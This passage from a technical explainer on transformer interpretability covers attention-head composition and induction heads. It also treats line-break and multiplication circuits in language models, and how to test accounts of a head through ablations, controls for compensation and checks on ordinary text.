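where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They subtract the value they would expect for random matrices of the same shape. A high result means that head 2 is able to read what head 1 writes, but it comes from the weights alone, so it doesn't show how much head 1 writes on real text.

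The first published diagram of these values was wrong because the software had reordered the matrices in each product, which changes this norm but not the eigenvalues. It showed the second-layer heads of a small model composing with only one first-layer head. In the corrected version, two of them also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

### Induction step by step

The best-known example of composition is induction, which continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If the text contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head predicts "B". In the text "blue vase green lamp blue", the model should attend from the second "blue" to "vase", but nothing about the word "vase" itself shows that it followed "blue".

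A first-layer head solves this by attending from each token to the previous one and adding that token's identity to the current token's vector. If $e_t$ is the embedding of token $t$, the vector at "vase" in "blue vase" becomes $e_{\text{vase}} + W_{OV}^{(1)} e_{\text{blue}}$. The second term encodes that the previous token was "blue".

At the second "blue", a second-layer head then uses $e_{\text{blue}}$ as its query. Its score for a position with token $t_j$ is proportional to

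$$e_{\text{blue}}^T\, W_{QK}^{(2)}\, e_{t_j} + e_{\text{blue}}^T\, W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)}\, e_{t_{j-1}}$$

The first term compares "blue" with the token at the key position, and an induction head has little use for it. The second is key composition. It is large if the product $W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)}$ matches each token with itself. Suppose a match adds 6 to the score and everything else adds 0:

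| Key position | What the first head wrote there | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue | (no previous token) | 0 | 0.002 |
| vase | previous token was "blue" | 6 | 0.990 |
| green | previous token was "vase" | 0 | 0.002 |
| lamp | previous token was "green" | 0 | 0.002 |
| blue | previous token was "lamp" | 0 | 0.002 |

The head's OV matrix copies "vase" to the last position, which raises the probability of "vase" as the next token. It should not copy the other information at "vase", such as "the previous token was 'blue'", because that could make the model predict "blue" again.

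If the last word were "red", all the scores would be 0 and the head would write a mixture of all five words. Trained induction heads avoid this by attending to the first token when there is no match, which makes that token an attention sink.

A head in a one-layer model can't do this, because the vector at "vase" contains only "vase" and perhaps its position. Such models instead copy earlier tokens that are generally likely to follow the current one. Elhage and colleagues found one case that comes close to induction. Their tokenizer keeps "Ralph" whole after a space but otherwise splits it into "R" and "alph". At "R", some heads attend to an earlier whole "Ralph" and predict "alph".

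We can't tell from an induction head's attention pattern how the model produced it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes evidence for a different mechanism in GPT-2, which stores position vectors in the residual stream. An earlier head attends from the second "blue" to the first and copies its position. The induction head then uses query composition to shift that position forward by one and attend to "vase". Models that keep position information out of the residual stream, such as those with rotary embeddings, can't use this method.

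### The findings of 2021 and 2022

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in small two-layer models without MLPs. The heads still worked on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, so they weren't relying on which words usually follow each other. The weights also indicated matching and copying, because the eigenvalues of both the key-composition term and the OV matrix were strongly positive for every induction head. Choosing heads with a lot of key composition doesn't guarantee positive eigenvalues, since those of a large product could just as well be negative.

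"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" reports that value composition mattered little in the two-layer model it examined most closely. The test froze the attention patterns and limited how many heads information could pass through on its way to the output. Letting information pass through two heads in a row hardly improved the predictions. The paper suggests that these two-head combinations, called virtual heads, might matter more in larger models.

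In March 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, meaning the improvement in a model's predictions as it sees more of a text. They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 500th and the 50th token. They studied 34 models, and in every one with more than one layer, in-context learning improved sharply during a short period early in training, just when induction heads formed. When they changed the architecture so that these heads could form earlier, or could form in a one-layer model, the improvement shifted in the same way.

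The evidence is much better for small models, where disabling induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, Olsson and colleagues had mostly correlations. They point out that other kinds of composition might appear in the same period as induction heads and account for much of the improvement.

Olsson and colleagues also found heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that did more than repeat text. One attended to the corresponding next word in another language. Another worked on lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, it put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same combination of categories. Both heads also continued repeated random tokens. They suggested that the same mechanism was matching more abstract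 features, but they couldn't check this in a model with MLPs.

### From matching tokens to matching features

Kamath and colleagues traced both steps of induction in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", and the model outputs "Sally".

In the first step, heads attend from "Sally" to the first "Aunt" and turn an "Aunt" feature into a "last token was Aunt" feature. Their attention scores come mainly from a match between a "first name" feature at the query position and a "title preceding name" feature at the key position. The key feature also responds to "Mr". These heads therefore act like previous-token heads, but they use the tokens' meaning. Distance probably matters too, since a name should attend to the nearest title when the text contains several. Kamath and colleagues left the effect of position for later work.

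In the second step, heads attend from the last "Aunt" to "Sally". They attend more to names, especially names of aunts or uncles. The intervention described earlier, which stopped the model from repeating "Sally", tested this step.

That intervention changed many heads at once, but when Kamath and colleagues froze the attention patterns of all other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a head in a later layer starts to do so. A test that changes only one head could therefore show no effect even if the model normally relies on that head.

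Luger and colleagues found heads in the same model that match features instead of identical tokens, a behavior they call fuzzy induction. Some match a word with its translation or its opposite, the first item of one list with the first item of another, or "aunt" with "uncle". In early layers, induction heads mostly match exact tokens, and fuzzy ones appear in the middle layers. A search for heads that follow repeated tokens can miss the fuzzy ones.

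The head that matches "gleam" with "dream" makes a fuzzy comparison, but it writes what a literal induction head would, since the strongest link through its OV matrix goes from "current token is a line break" to "say a line break".

Copying the foreign word isn't enough for translation, because it would give the wrong answer. Olsson and colleagues noticed that their translation head didn't always raise the probability of the right word directly, and guessed that later layers complete the translation. A head could copy a word's meaning in the ordinary way, and those layers could then determine the language.

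In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this in four open models with around 7 billion parameters. They looked for heads that copy whole words or names that the model splits into several tokens, such as "waxwing". They ran the model on a text that repeats such a word, took a head's output from just before the repetition, and inserted it into a run where the first mention was missing. If this made the word's second token more likely, the head had probably carried more than the next token.

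These concept induction heads tend to attend to the last token of a word, where information about the whole word is available. Literal induction heads attend to the token they are about to copy. Few heads ranked highly for both. Feucht and colleagues then disabled the top heads of each kind by replacing their outputs with averages:

| Task in Llama-2-7b | Without token induction heads | Without concept induction heads |
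|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense tokens | Fails | Unaffected |
| Copying English words | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Translation, synonyms and antonyms | Mostly unaffected | Accuracy drops |

With 32 token induction heads disabled, Llama-2-7b paraphrased sentences it should have copied. Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop in a shorter form. Results for Pythia-6.9b were less clear, and the separation was weaker for single-token words.

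This complicates the 2022 hypothesis. Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by their ability to repeat random tokens, and showed that such heads can also do more abstract matching. But if different heads do most of the translating, counting only the heads that repeat random tokens misses part of in-context learning. The two kinds of head may still be related, since some of the strongest concept heads in OLMo-2-7b were good at copying single tokens earlier in training.

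### Why paths are hard to trace

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, we know which heads to look at. Usually we only know that a feature in one layer affects a feature several layers later. If we hold the attention patterns fixed, we can calculate the total effect easily, but it combines every chain of heads that could have carried the information.

The number of paths between two layers grows exponentially with the distance between them. In each layer, the information can either stay in the residual stream or pass through one of $H$ heads, so there are $(H+1)^L$ paths across $L$ layers. With 12 heads per layer and 10 layers, there are about 138 billion paths, so we can't list them all to find out which heads mattered.

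Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by describing the residual stream with features at every layer and drawing links only between neighbouring layers. Information can then pass through at most one head per link. Each link is the sum of a part that goes through attention, a part that goes through the MLP, and a part that simply stays in the residual stream. Suppose feature $c$ at position $j$ affects feature $t$ at position $i$ in the next layer. The loading of head $h$ on this link, as defined earlier, is

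$$\ell_h = f_c(j)\, f_t(i)\; A^{(h)}_{ij}\; d_t^T\, W_{OV}^{(h)}\, d_c$$

Adding up the loadings of all heads in the layer gives the part that goes through attention, so a head's share of that part is

$$\frac{\ell_h}{\sum_{h'} \ell_{h'}}$$

For example, suppose one head attends to $j$ with a weight of 0.8 and has $d_t^T W_{OV} d_c = 0.5$, while another attends with a weight of 0.1 but has $d_t^T W_{OV} d_c = 2$. If the activations are 2 and 3, the loadings are 2.4 and 1.2. The first head accounts for only two thirds of the total, even though it attends eight times as strongly as the second. If some loadings are negative, some shares may be larger than one, and it's better to look at the loadings themselves.

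Loadings and QK attribution can also be used together to trace key composition. If QK attribution shows that a "last token was Aunt" feature raised a head's score, the loadings on that feature's incoming links identify the heads that wrote it.

One drawback is that links through MLPs are no longer linear. Kamath and colleagues approximate them with a gradient, which describes how the output responds to a very small change and may be misleading for larger ones. The chains of features also become longer, because information that stays in the residual stream for ten layers now appears as ten features in a row.

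Features that describe a layer's attention output would also limit each link to one head. An update in the Transformer Circuits Thread replaces the whole layer with a multitoken transcoder, in which each feature has its own mixture of the heads' attention patterns. Errors built up in both methods, as described earlier.

### Deciding when to break a line

Emails, source code and scanned articles often have a maximum line width. To predict a line break, a model has to count the characters in the current line, compare the count with the width of earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and the model usually predicted the breaks correctly by the third line.

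In the main example, lines have up to 50 characters and the current line already has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more, including its space and full stop, so the model predicts a line break.

Heads in the first layer roughly estimate the number of characters since the last line break. Each attends to the line break for a certain number of tokens, then spreads its attention over the recent tokens. As in the RASP program that counts letters with a marker, the weight on the line break shows how far the text has moved past it. The head converts this distance into characters at about four per token and corrects for longer or shorter tokens. Five of these heads together predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93 (1 would be perfect). Adding heads from the second layer, which also use the first layer's estimate, raises this to 0.97.

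**Curved representations.** Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream vectors for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages formed a twisting curve, even though a linear function of the residual stream predicts the count very well. Six dimensions captured 95% of the curve's variance. The feature dictionary describes the curve with ten features, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters.

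Comparing the count $c$ with the width $w$ would be difficult if each had only one direction. Their pair term would be proportional to $cw$, so a line with 30 of 100 characters would get a higher score (3,000) than a line with 38 of 40 (1,520), although only the second is about to end. Extra terms that pair each number with a constant could provide $w - c$. But the model would still have to fit 150 distinguishable values along one direction, and normalisation limits how long a vector can be.

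On a circle, the comparison is easy. Suppose each character turns both representations by an angle $\theta$, so that the count is at the angle $\theta c$ and the width at $\theta w$. If the QK matrix rotates the width back by $\theta\epsilon$, the score is

$$\begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta c & \sin\theta c \end{pmatrix} R(-\theta\epsilon) \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta w \\ \sin\theta w \end{pmatrix} = \cos\big(\theta(w - c - \epsilon)\big)$$

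This is highest when exactly $\epsilon$ characters remain, whatever the line width. The single-layer solution for finding two numbers with a given sum uses the same method.

One circle gives a very broad peak. If each character turns the vector by 2°, being off by five characters lowers the score by only 1.5%. If we add two circles that turn by 4° and 6° per character and average the three, the same error lowers the score by 7%. These three circles use six dimensions, as many as the curve in the model, though the real curve isn't exactly made of circles. The added circles also create ripples, so the similarity can become negative as counts get further apart and then positive again. Softmax keeps these smaller peaks from having much effect.

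The model stores the width of a line at the line break that ends it. Gurnee and colleagues found "boundary heads" that compare this width with the character count at the current position. The model represents the count and the width along two curves, and the QK matrix aligns each count with a slightly larger width. As a result, the head attends to the line break when the current line is nearly full.

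QK attribution first pointed to this comparison. The top feature pair matched "the current character count is 35–50" with "the previous line was 40–60 characters long". The features describe the comparison correctly but split one rotation into many separate matches, which Gurnee and colleagues call a complexity tax.

One boundary head isn't enough, because its attention rises and falls as the line fills up. One of them gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters remaining. The model uses sets of about three heads with different offsets. Each writes almost entirely along one direction, and what changes is mainly how much it writes. If $A_h$ is the weight that head $h$ puts on the line break and $u_h$ is its direction, together they write roughly

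$$A_1 u_1 + A_2 u_2 + A_3 u_3$$

This sum follows a curve in two dimensions and separates all the relevant counts of remaining characters. As with the concordance heads, the attention weights contain the result of the comparison.

**Choosing the next token.** The model now has the number of characters remaining on the line and a prediction of the next word at the same position, so it no longer needs attention to combine them. Near the end of the model, the remaining space and the length of the predicted word are represented in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. When positions were scored using such a boundary, a real line break scored higher than another position 91% of the time.

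An MLP can provide the threshold needed to turn that difference into a decision. A late feature becomes active only when the next word would be too long to fit. It raises the probability of a line break and lowers that of "aluminum". Gurnee and colleagues think this explanation is incomplete because it doesn't cover words made of several tokens or cases where several next words of different lengths are possible.

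Removing the six dimensions for the character count had a large effect on the model's loss only where the next token was a line break. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the count in the main example with the average vector for a different count, the model changed its prediction about the line break. Both tests gave similar results for the two dimensions that represent the remaining characters.

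The researchers also predicted a mistake the model would make. Some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one also attend to "@@", which marks positions in lists of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the prompt drew attention away from the line break and disrupted the model's prediction, even though the line lengths hadn't changed. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect. The few with a large effect were mostly related to code, and they also tended to distract the counting heads.

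It is still unclear how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeats the set-up with open models and finds that size alone doesn't determine how well a model predicts line breaks. Some large models may therefore use a different mechanism from the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Multiplying four-digit numbers

In long multiplication, each digit of the answer depends on several pairs of digits and a carry. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) studied a small model, with two layers of four heads each, that multiplies two four-digit numbers without writing down any steps. Its training examples first included the intermediate steps, which the researchers then gradually removed. The model reached 100% accuracy, while the same model trained only on questions and answers got less than 1% right.

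Number the digits of both factors from the right, starting with $a_0$ and $b_0$. With the carry included, the running sum for digit $k$ of the answer is

$$\hat{c}_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + \left\lfloor \frac{\hat{c}_{k-1}}{10} \right\rfloor, \qquad c_k = \hat{c}_k \bmod 10$$

For 8331 × 5015, the first three digits from the right are:

| Digit | Products | Carry | Running sum | Answer digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
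| $c_0$ | 1×5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| $c_1$ | 3×5 + 1×1 | 0 | 16 | 6 |
| $c_2$ | 3×5 + 3×1 + 1×0 | 1 | 19 | 9 |

A head compares positions in pairs, but $c_2$ depends on six products of digit pairs, so the model splits the work across two layers. In the first, each head usually attends to two digits, one from each factor, and stores information about them at the current position. In the second, heads attend to the positions that hold the pairs needed for $c_2$.

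When the model predicts $c_2$, two second-layer heads read from several earlier positions. One is the position of $b_0$, where first-layer heads have stored the pair $a_2$ and $b_0$. Another is the position of $b_2$, which holds two pairs, $a_1$ with $b_1$ and $a_0$ with $b_2$. The position of $c_0$ holds the two pairs that determine the carry from $c_1$. (Bai and colleagues aren't sure how the model gets $a_0 b_0$, which matters little for this digit.)

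The paper says that attention heads form partial products, but the head's output is a weighted sum of two vectors:

$$\alpha\, W_{OV}\, e_a + (1 - \alpha)\, W_{OV}\, e_b$$

Here $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the embeddings of the two digits, and $\alpha$ is the weight on the first. The possible outputs form a Minkowski sum, the set of all points made by adding a point from one set to a point from another. It contains a point for each pair of digits, but the head hasn't multiplied the two embeddings together.

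A later component can look up the product only if pairs with different products give different outputs. If the digits were evenly spaced along a line and $\alpha$ were one half, 2 and 6 would give the same output as 3 and 5, although the products are 12 and 15. Ten evenly spaced points on a circle avoid most such collisions, because only pairs of opposite points have the same sum. A second circle that turns twice as fast separates those pairs too. Swapping the two digits still gives the same output, which is harmless because the product is also the same.

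The model's digits have this kind of structure. Bai and colleagues could reconstruct the digit embeddings fairly well from a few sine and cosine waves and a component that separates even from odd digits. In the last layer, the ten digits form the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other.

The multiplication probably happens in the first layer's MLP. Bai and colleagues could read the running sum $\hat{c}_k$ from the vectors after the second layer's attention and before its MLP, with a much smaller error than in the model that failed. By that point, the information has passed through only the first layer's MLP. The second layer's heads can then add up the products, and the last MLP can turn a running sum such as 19 into the digit 9.

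The evidence for this division of labour is less direct than for line breaks. Bai and colleagues changed individual input digits and confirmed that the expected answer digits changed. For the storage and retrieval of pairs, however, they rely mainly on attention patterns averaged over 1,000 examples, which show that the necessary digits are available at the correct positions. Removing a stored pair and checking whether the answer changes accordingly would be a stronger test.

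One experiment tested whether the running sum $\hat{c}_k$ helps a model learn. The same small model was trained without any intermediate steps, but with an extra reward for making $\hat{c}_k$ linearly readable from the outputs of two second-layer heads. Its accuracy rose to 99%, so two layers are enough and the difficulty lies in training. With ordinary training, even a 12-layer model never learned the middle digits $c_3$ to $c_6$. The model with the extra reward also stored digit pairs in its first layer, but one of its second-layer heads attended to all the necessary digits at once. Two models of the same size can therefore solve the task with somewhat different attention patterns.

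Bai and colleagues blame the failure on long-range dependencies, which ordinary training doesn't teach the model to use. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that these dependencies are long only because of how the calculation is laid out, not because of multiplication itself. In the method taught at school, each step involves only two digits and a carry. This argument doesn't contradict the analysis of the small model. That model has to produce each digit in two layers from factors written in a row, so its attention has to bring distant digits together.

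## Checking an account of a head

Most of the explanations so far came from a small number of prompts, and an account that fits those may fail on the next one. The following steps test an account, starting from the prompt where someone found it and ending with ordinary text:

1. Write down what the account predicts, including cases in which the head should not attend.
2. Change only the variable that the account names, and only where the head computes its queries or its keys.
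3. Make a random change of the same size and compare the effects.
4. Repeat the test with other heads frozen, to see whether they compensate.
5. Vary the input over the whole range that the account covers.
6. Read the head on ordinary text and count how many cases fit.

### Predictions that can fail

A description such as "attends to relevant words" fits almost any attention pattern. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, avoid this by writing each account as a Python program. They showed a language model a summary of one head's attention on simple stories and asked for a program that reproduces the attention weights from the text alone. If $A$ holds the real weights and $\hat{A}$ the predicted ones, the score on new stories is

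$$\frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}$$

A perfect program scores 1. If a head puts 0.8 and 0.2 of its weight on two tokens and the program puts all of its weight on the first, the score is 0.8/1.2, or 0.67.

The best program for each head scored 0.69 on average in GPT-2 small and 0.79 in Llama-3B. But many heads attend mostly to the first token, so a program that always picks this token can score well without explaining what the head does the rest of the time. Hayes and colleagues therefore also ran the models with the programs' weights in place of the real ones. Programs from the wrong category raised perplexity by over 1,000% after replacing only 5 to 10% of the heads. In GPT-2 small and Llama-3B, the right programs did less damage than deleting the same heads. In TinyLlama-1.1B, they did no better than deletion until about a quarter of the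 heads were replaced. If the model hardly needs a head, a program's success in replacing it is only weak evidence that the program describes the head correctly.

### The named change and the random one

Changing a query affects where one position attends, while changing a key affects every position that could attend to it. Replacing a variable's value is usually better than removing it, because we can then test whether the account predicts the new answer.

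Matching the size of a random change to the change being tested is harder than it sounds. Gurnee and colleagues compared removing the directions for the character count with removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. If the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, a random six-dimensional subspace contains on average 0.15% of a vector's squared length. Six directions chosen because the vectors vary along them will usually contain much more, so removing them is a bigger change. The result is still convincing because the damage occurred mainly at line breaks, which a bigger change alone wouldn't explain.

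A random vector of the right length can also be too weak a control. Only about 1.6% of its squared length affects the scores of a head with 64 dimensions. A fairer comparison uses random directions from the part of the residual stream that the head reads, or other features active at the same position.

### When other components compensate

Removing a head may hardly change the output even if the model was using it, because later components can make up for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) named this the Hydra effect after they disabled one attention layer and saw another compensate. It happened even in models trained without dropout, a method that could teach a model to compensate because it randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

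The best-known case is the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, where three heads copy the correct one of two names to the output. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three, and the margin between the two names' logits fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding these eight at their normal outputs lowered the margin by a further 0.57, so removal alone had shown only about a third of the total drop.

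To find unidentified backups, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of removing each head, both in the intact model and in the model without the three main heads. Backups are the heads whose effect grows most. In this task, a randomly chosen known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. As a control, they drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and picked the 16 sets at similar depths to the main heads whose removal did the most similar amount of damage. When they removed these sets instead of the main heads, the figure fell to 40%, so the method doesn't just find heads that react to any damage.

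Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much other components compensate when a head is removed, using ordinary text. A head's direct effect is what its output adds to the correct token's logit without passing through later heads or MLPs. If removing a head takes away a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, other components have made up for 0.3. They found compensation for many heads in later layers, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the logit rose when a head was removed.

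Some of the compensation after heads are removed has causes other than heads taking over each other's work. Some heads lower the logit of whatever token the model is about to predict, and they suppress it less when the heads that promote it are gone. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) attributes 39% of the compensation in the indirect-object task to two such heads. Normalisation also contributes, because removing a head's output usually shortens the residual stream vector, and dividing by a smaller length makes everything else larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat the figure as rough. They advise against setting outputs to zero because this changes the vector's length the most.

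Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation in general is the release of an opposition that already exists in the intact model. They had four models judge statements as true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the verdict. They then moved these neurons gradually from their normal value ($\lambda = 1$) through a neutral one ($\lambda = 0$) to the value for the opposite verdict ($\lambda = -1$). A backup that switches on only when the signal disappears would contribute a constant amount and then suddenly more. Instead, the contributions of later components roughly followed a straight line:

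$$E(\lambda) = E(0) + \gamma\lambda$$

The slope $\gamma$ differed reliably from zero for 68 of 81 components. It was negative for 52 of them, which means they counteracted the main neurons all along. The researchers had selected the components for their effect on words related to truth or falsity, so they weren't a random sample. A deletion could not have distinguished the two explanations, because it gives only one point on the line. Changing a variable in several steps is therefore better than removing it.

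### Testing in both directions

Suppose two heads both carry the answer and either one is enough. Disturbing one of them in a working run changes nothing, so neither seems to matter. But if we start from a run in which both are wrong and restore one, the output becomes correct. If the model needs both heads, disturbing one changes the output, but restoring only one has no effect.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call the difference between the two results an interaction. Let $Y$ be the output of the working run, $Y'$ that of the altered run, $Y_{-}$ that of the working run with one head disturbed, and $Y'_{+}$ that of the altered run with the same head restored. The interaction is then

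$$(Y - Y_{-}) - (Y'_{+} - Y')$$

If a right output scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, this value is −1 when either head alone is enough and +1 when the model needs both.

The correlation between the tests' rankings of all heads was as high as 0.996 when the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. It fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium for less similar prompts in the indirect-object task. It therefore helps to use closely matched prompts and to test in both directions.

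Adding up the effects of single heads can also be misleading. In GPT-2 small, replacing the outputs of all 144 heads with those from an altered prompt reduced the margin less than replacing only the 26 heads in the known circuit for the task did.

### How much compensation hides

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured compensation on the indirect-object task in six Pythia models of different sizes. They removed enough name-retrieving heads to cut the direct contribution to the margin by about 0.8 logits, and measured how far the margin actually fell. They repeated this while holding the main backup heads at their normal outputs, then again while also holding the heads that suppress the predicted name.

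| Model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in margin | With backup heads held | With suppressing heads held too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the three smallest models, the margin rose slightly, so looking only at the output would suggest that the heads did nothing useful. In the largest model, most of the loss reached the output, but the backup heads still prevented another 0.30 logits of loss. All of these prompts came from templates for a single task, so compensation may not shrink with model size on other tasks. The "Aunt Sally" test by Kamath and colleagues suggests that compensation also occurs in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

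The result of the test depends on what we freeze. If we freeze only the attention patterns, other heads can't change where they attend but can still carry altered information. Freezing their outputs also blocks heads that normally build on the one being tested, as an induction head builds on a previous-token head. In the 2.8B model, freezing both groups of heads made the loss twice as large as the contribution removed, so freezing does more than cancel the compensation. A study should therefore report results with and without freezing.

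### One head, three behaviours

Even a careful intervention shows what a head does only on the prompts we chose. Luger and colleagues used HeadVis to read several heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku on ordinary text, including two that researchers had already explained for a particular task.

An early head from the line-breaking study helps measure the width of a line by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, the same head also joins the parts of split words, for example by attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". It also joins the two tokens of a year such as 1776.

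The three behaviours could all be the same behaviour if the head represents their tokens similarly. Luger and colleagues checked this by taking the token pairs for which the head writes the most and applying principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the head's queries, keys and outputs. In all three, the behaviours formed separate clusters. PCA can mislead because clusters may differ along directions that hardly affect the score, so they use it only to find hypotheses. But few of the examples they looked at fell outside the three behaviours, and they are fairly confident that the behaviours are distinct. Splitting the head into one head per behaviour would be a more direct test.

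The same head attends strongly only for the years from 1000 to 1986, which neither its attention patterns nor its QK attributions had revealed. Only 13 of the 1,000 years from 1000 to 1999 are exceptions, so a random sample of 50 years would miss all of them about half the time. Testing every year in a fixed prompt takes little compute and can't miss them.

### A head without a clear description

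Another head picks the right option in multiple-choice questions by matching "correct answer" features. Interventions had supported this account, but none of the examples that most activate the head are multiple-choice questions. One is code that classifies sentiment, and another is a dialogue between two speakers. According to Luger and colleagues, answering questions is one case of a more general behavior. When the model is about to produce content that matches something it has marked as relevant, the head attends to the marked content and copies it.

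It isn't clear whether this is one behaviour or many similar ones. PCA shows a single cloud without clusters, but the features involved are different in each case, and the query feature for multiple-choice questions is never active together with the key feature for sentiment. Luger and colleagues therefore compared features as the head's key matrix represents them:

$$\cos(W_K d_a,\; W_K d_c)$$

The features closest to "correct answer" marked other kinds of relevant content, although their directions are almost perpendicular in the residual stream. For a year feature in the line-width head, all of the closest features were about years.

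Some features would be close by chance. If the head had 64 dimensions and the dictionary's 10 million features pointed in random directions, the closest one to any given direction would have a cosine of about 0.6 with it. But chance wouldn't select features with related meanings, so finding them is reasonable evidence for a single behaviour.

Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head does one thing, but they aren't fully convinced. They looked at only a handful of examples, and the description "relevant content" is too vague to test. With a more precise description, they could check every example in the dataset and find the ones that don't fit.

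### The head that avoids matches

A third head, in the middle layers, attends mostly between places, people and teams. In one text it attended from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd, but not from "Nets", the team he is best known for. This suggested that the head tends not to attend between members of the same set. Luger and colleagues tested the head on their own sentences, and from "Madrid" it attended to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than to Modrić, who did.

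They then generated 185 sentences that list five cities and say they are all in one country, though one is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. By chance, this would happen about 20% of the time.

A head that detects the odd one out in any list would also pass this test. That can't be the whole explanation, because the next test used countries and cities from separate prompts. Luger and colleagues computed a query for each country and a key for each city, then subtracted the average query from each query and the average key from each key.

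| Comparison | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| Country and its own cities, in the residual stream | +0.17 |
| Country's query and its own cities' keys | −0.47 |
| Country's query and other cities' keys | +0.01 |

The head's weights thus turn a positive similarity into a negative one. The foreign city gets the most attention because the head lowers the domestic cities' scores, not because it raises the foreign city's. For example, if the four domestic cities score −3 and the foreign one scores 0, the foreign city gets 83% of the five cities' combined attention.

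QK attribution also helped explain a puzzling example from ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to "a" (in "we've had a real laugh") with a weight of 0.87. The attribution showed an Ivory Coast feature at the query position interacting with a Zambian feature at "a". An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and written the Zambian feature at "a".

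Luger and colleagues then replaced "Ivory Coast" with other names:

| Name in the text | Weight on "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 |
| 51 other African countries (median) | 0.27 |

The weights are in the predicted order, but the median of 0.27 is much closer to Zambia's weight than to Ivory Coast's. So being a different country explains only part of the original attention, and something more specific to Ivory Coast must explain the rest.

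Many other ordinary examples don't clearly fit the account. Some have nothing to do with places, and in others the head attends between places in the same region with no outsider among them. Luger and colleagues conclude that they have found part of what the head does with places.

### What to ask of a published claim

The evidence a reader should demand depends on how much the claim covers.

| Claim | Evidence to ask for |
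|---|---|
| The head attends here because of this match | A change to the named features in the queries or keys only, its effect on the weights of all key positions, and a random change that affects the head's input equally |
| The model relies on the head for this task | The effect on the output, with and without other heads frozen, and in both directions |
| The head does this whenever the pattern occurs | Results for the full range of inputs, including those where the head should not attend |
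| This is what the head does | A random sample of ordinary text on which the head is active, with the share of cases that fit |

The last two claims need different numbers, one for how often the prediction holds when the pattern is present and one for how much of the head's activity the pattern explains. For the head that avoids matches, the first number is 98% on constructed sentences, but Luger and colleagues describe the second only in words. A rough estimate of the second would take little work. Someone could draw 200 random cases in which the head writes a lot and have a person or a model judge whether each fits a description written beforehand. If 60 of them fit, the account would cover about 30% of such cases, give or take 6 percentage points.

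## When a behaviour does not fit inside one head

An account of a head can fail its tests because the head is the wrong unit to explain. If the head is polysemantic, meaning it has several unrelated behaviours, we can try to split it. If several heads share one behaviour, we can try to collect the pieces from each. A behaviour may also fit in one head but use so many directions that no short list of features describes it, and then neither step helps.

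### Polysemantic heads

An MLP neuron multiplies its activation, a single number, by one fixed direction. If the neuron responds to both academic citations and Korean text, it writes along the same direction in both cases, so later layers need other neurons to tell the two apart. Each feature is then represented by a combination of neurons, which is called superposition.

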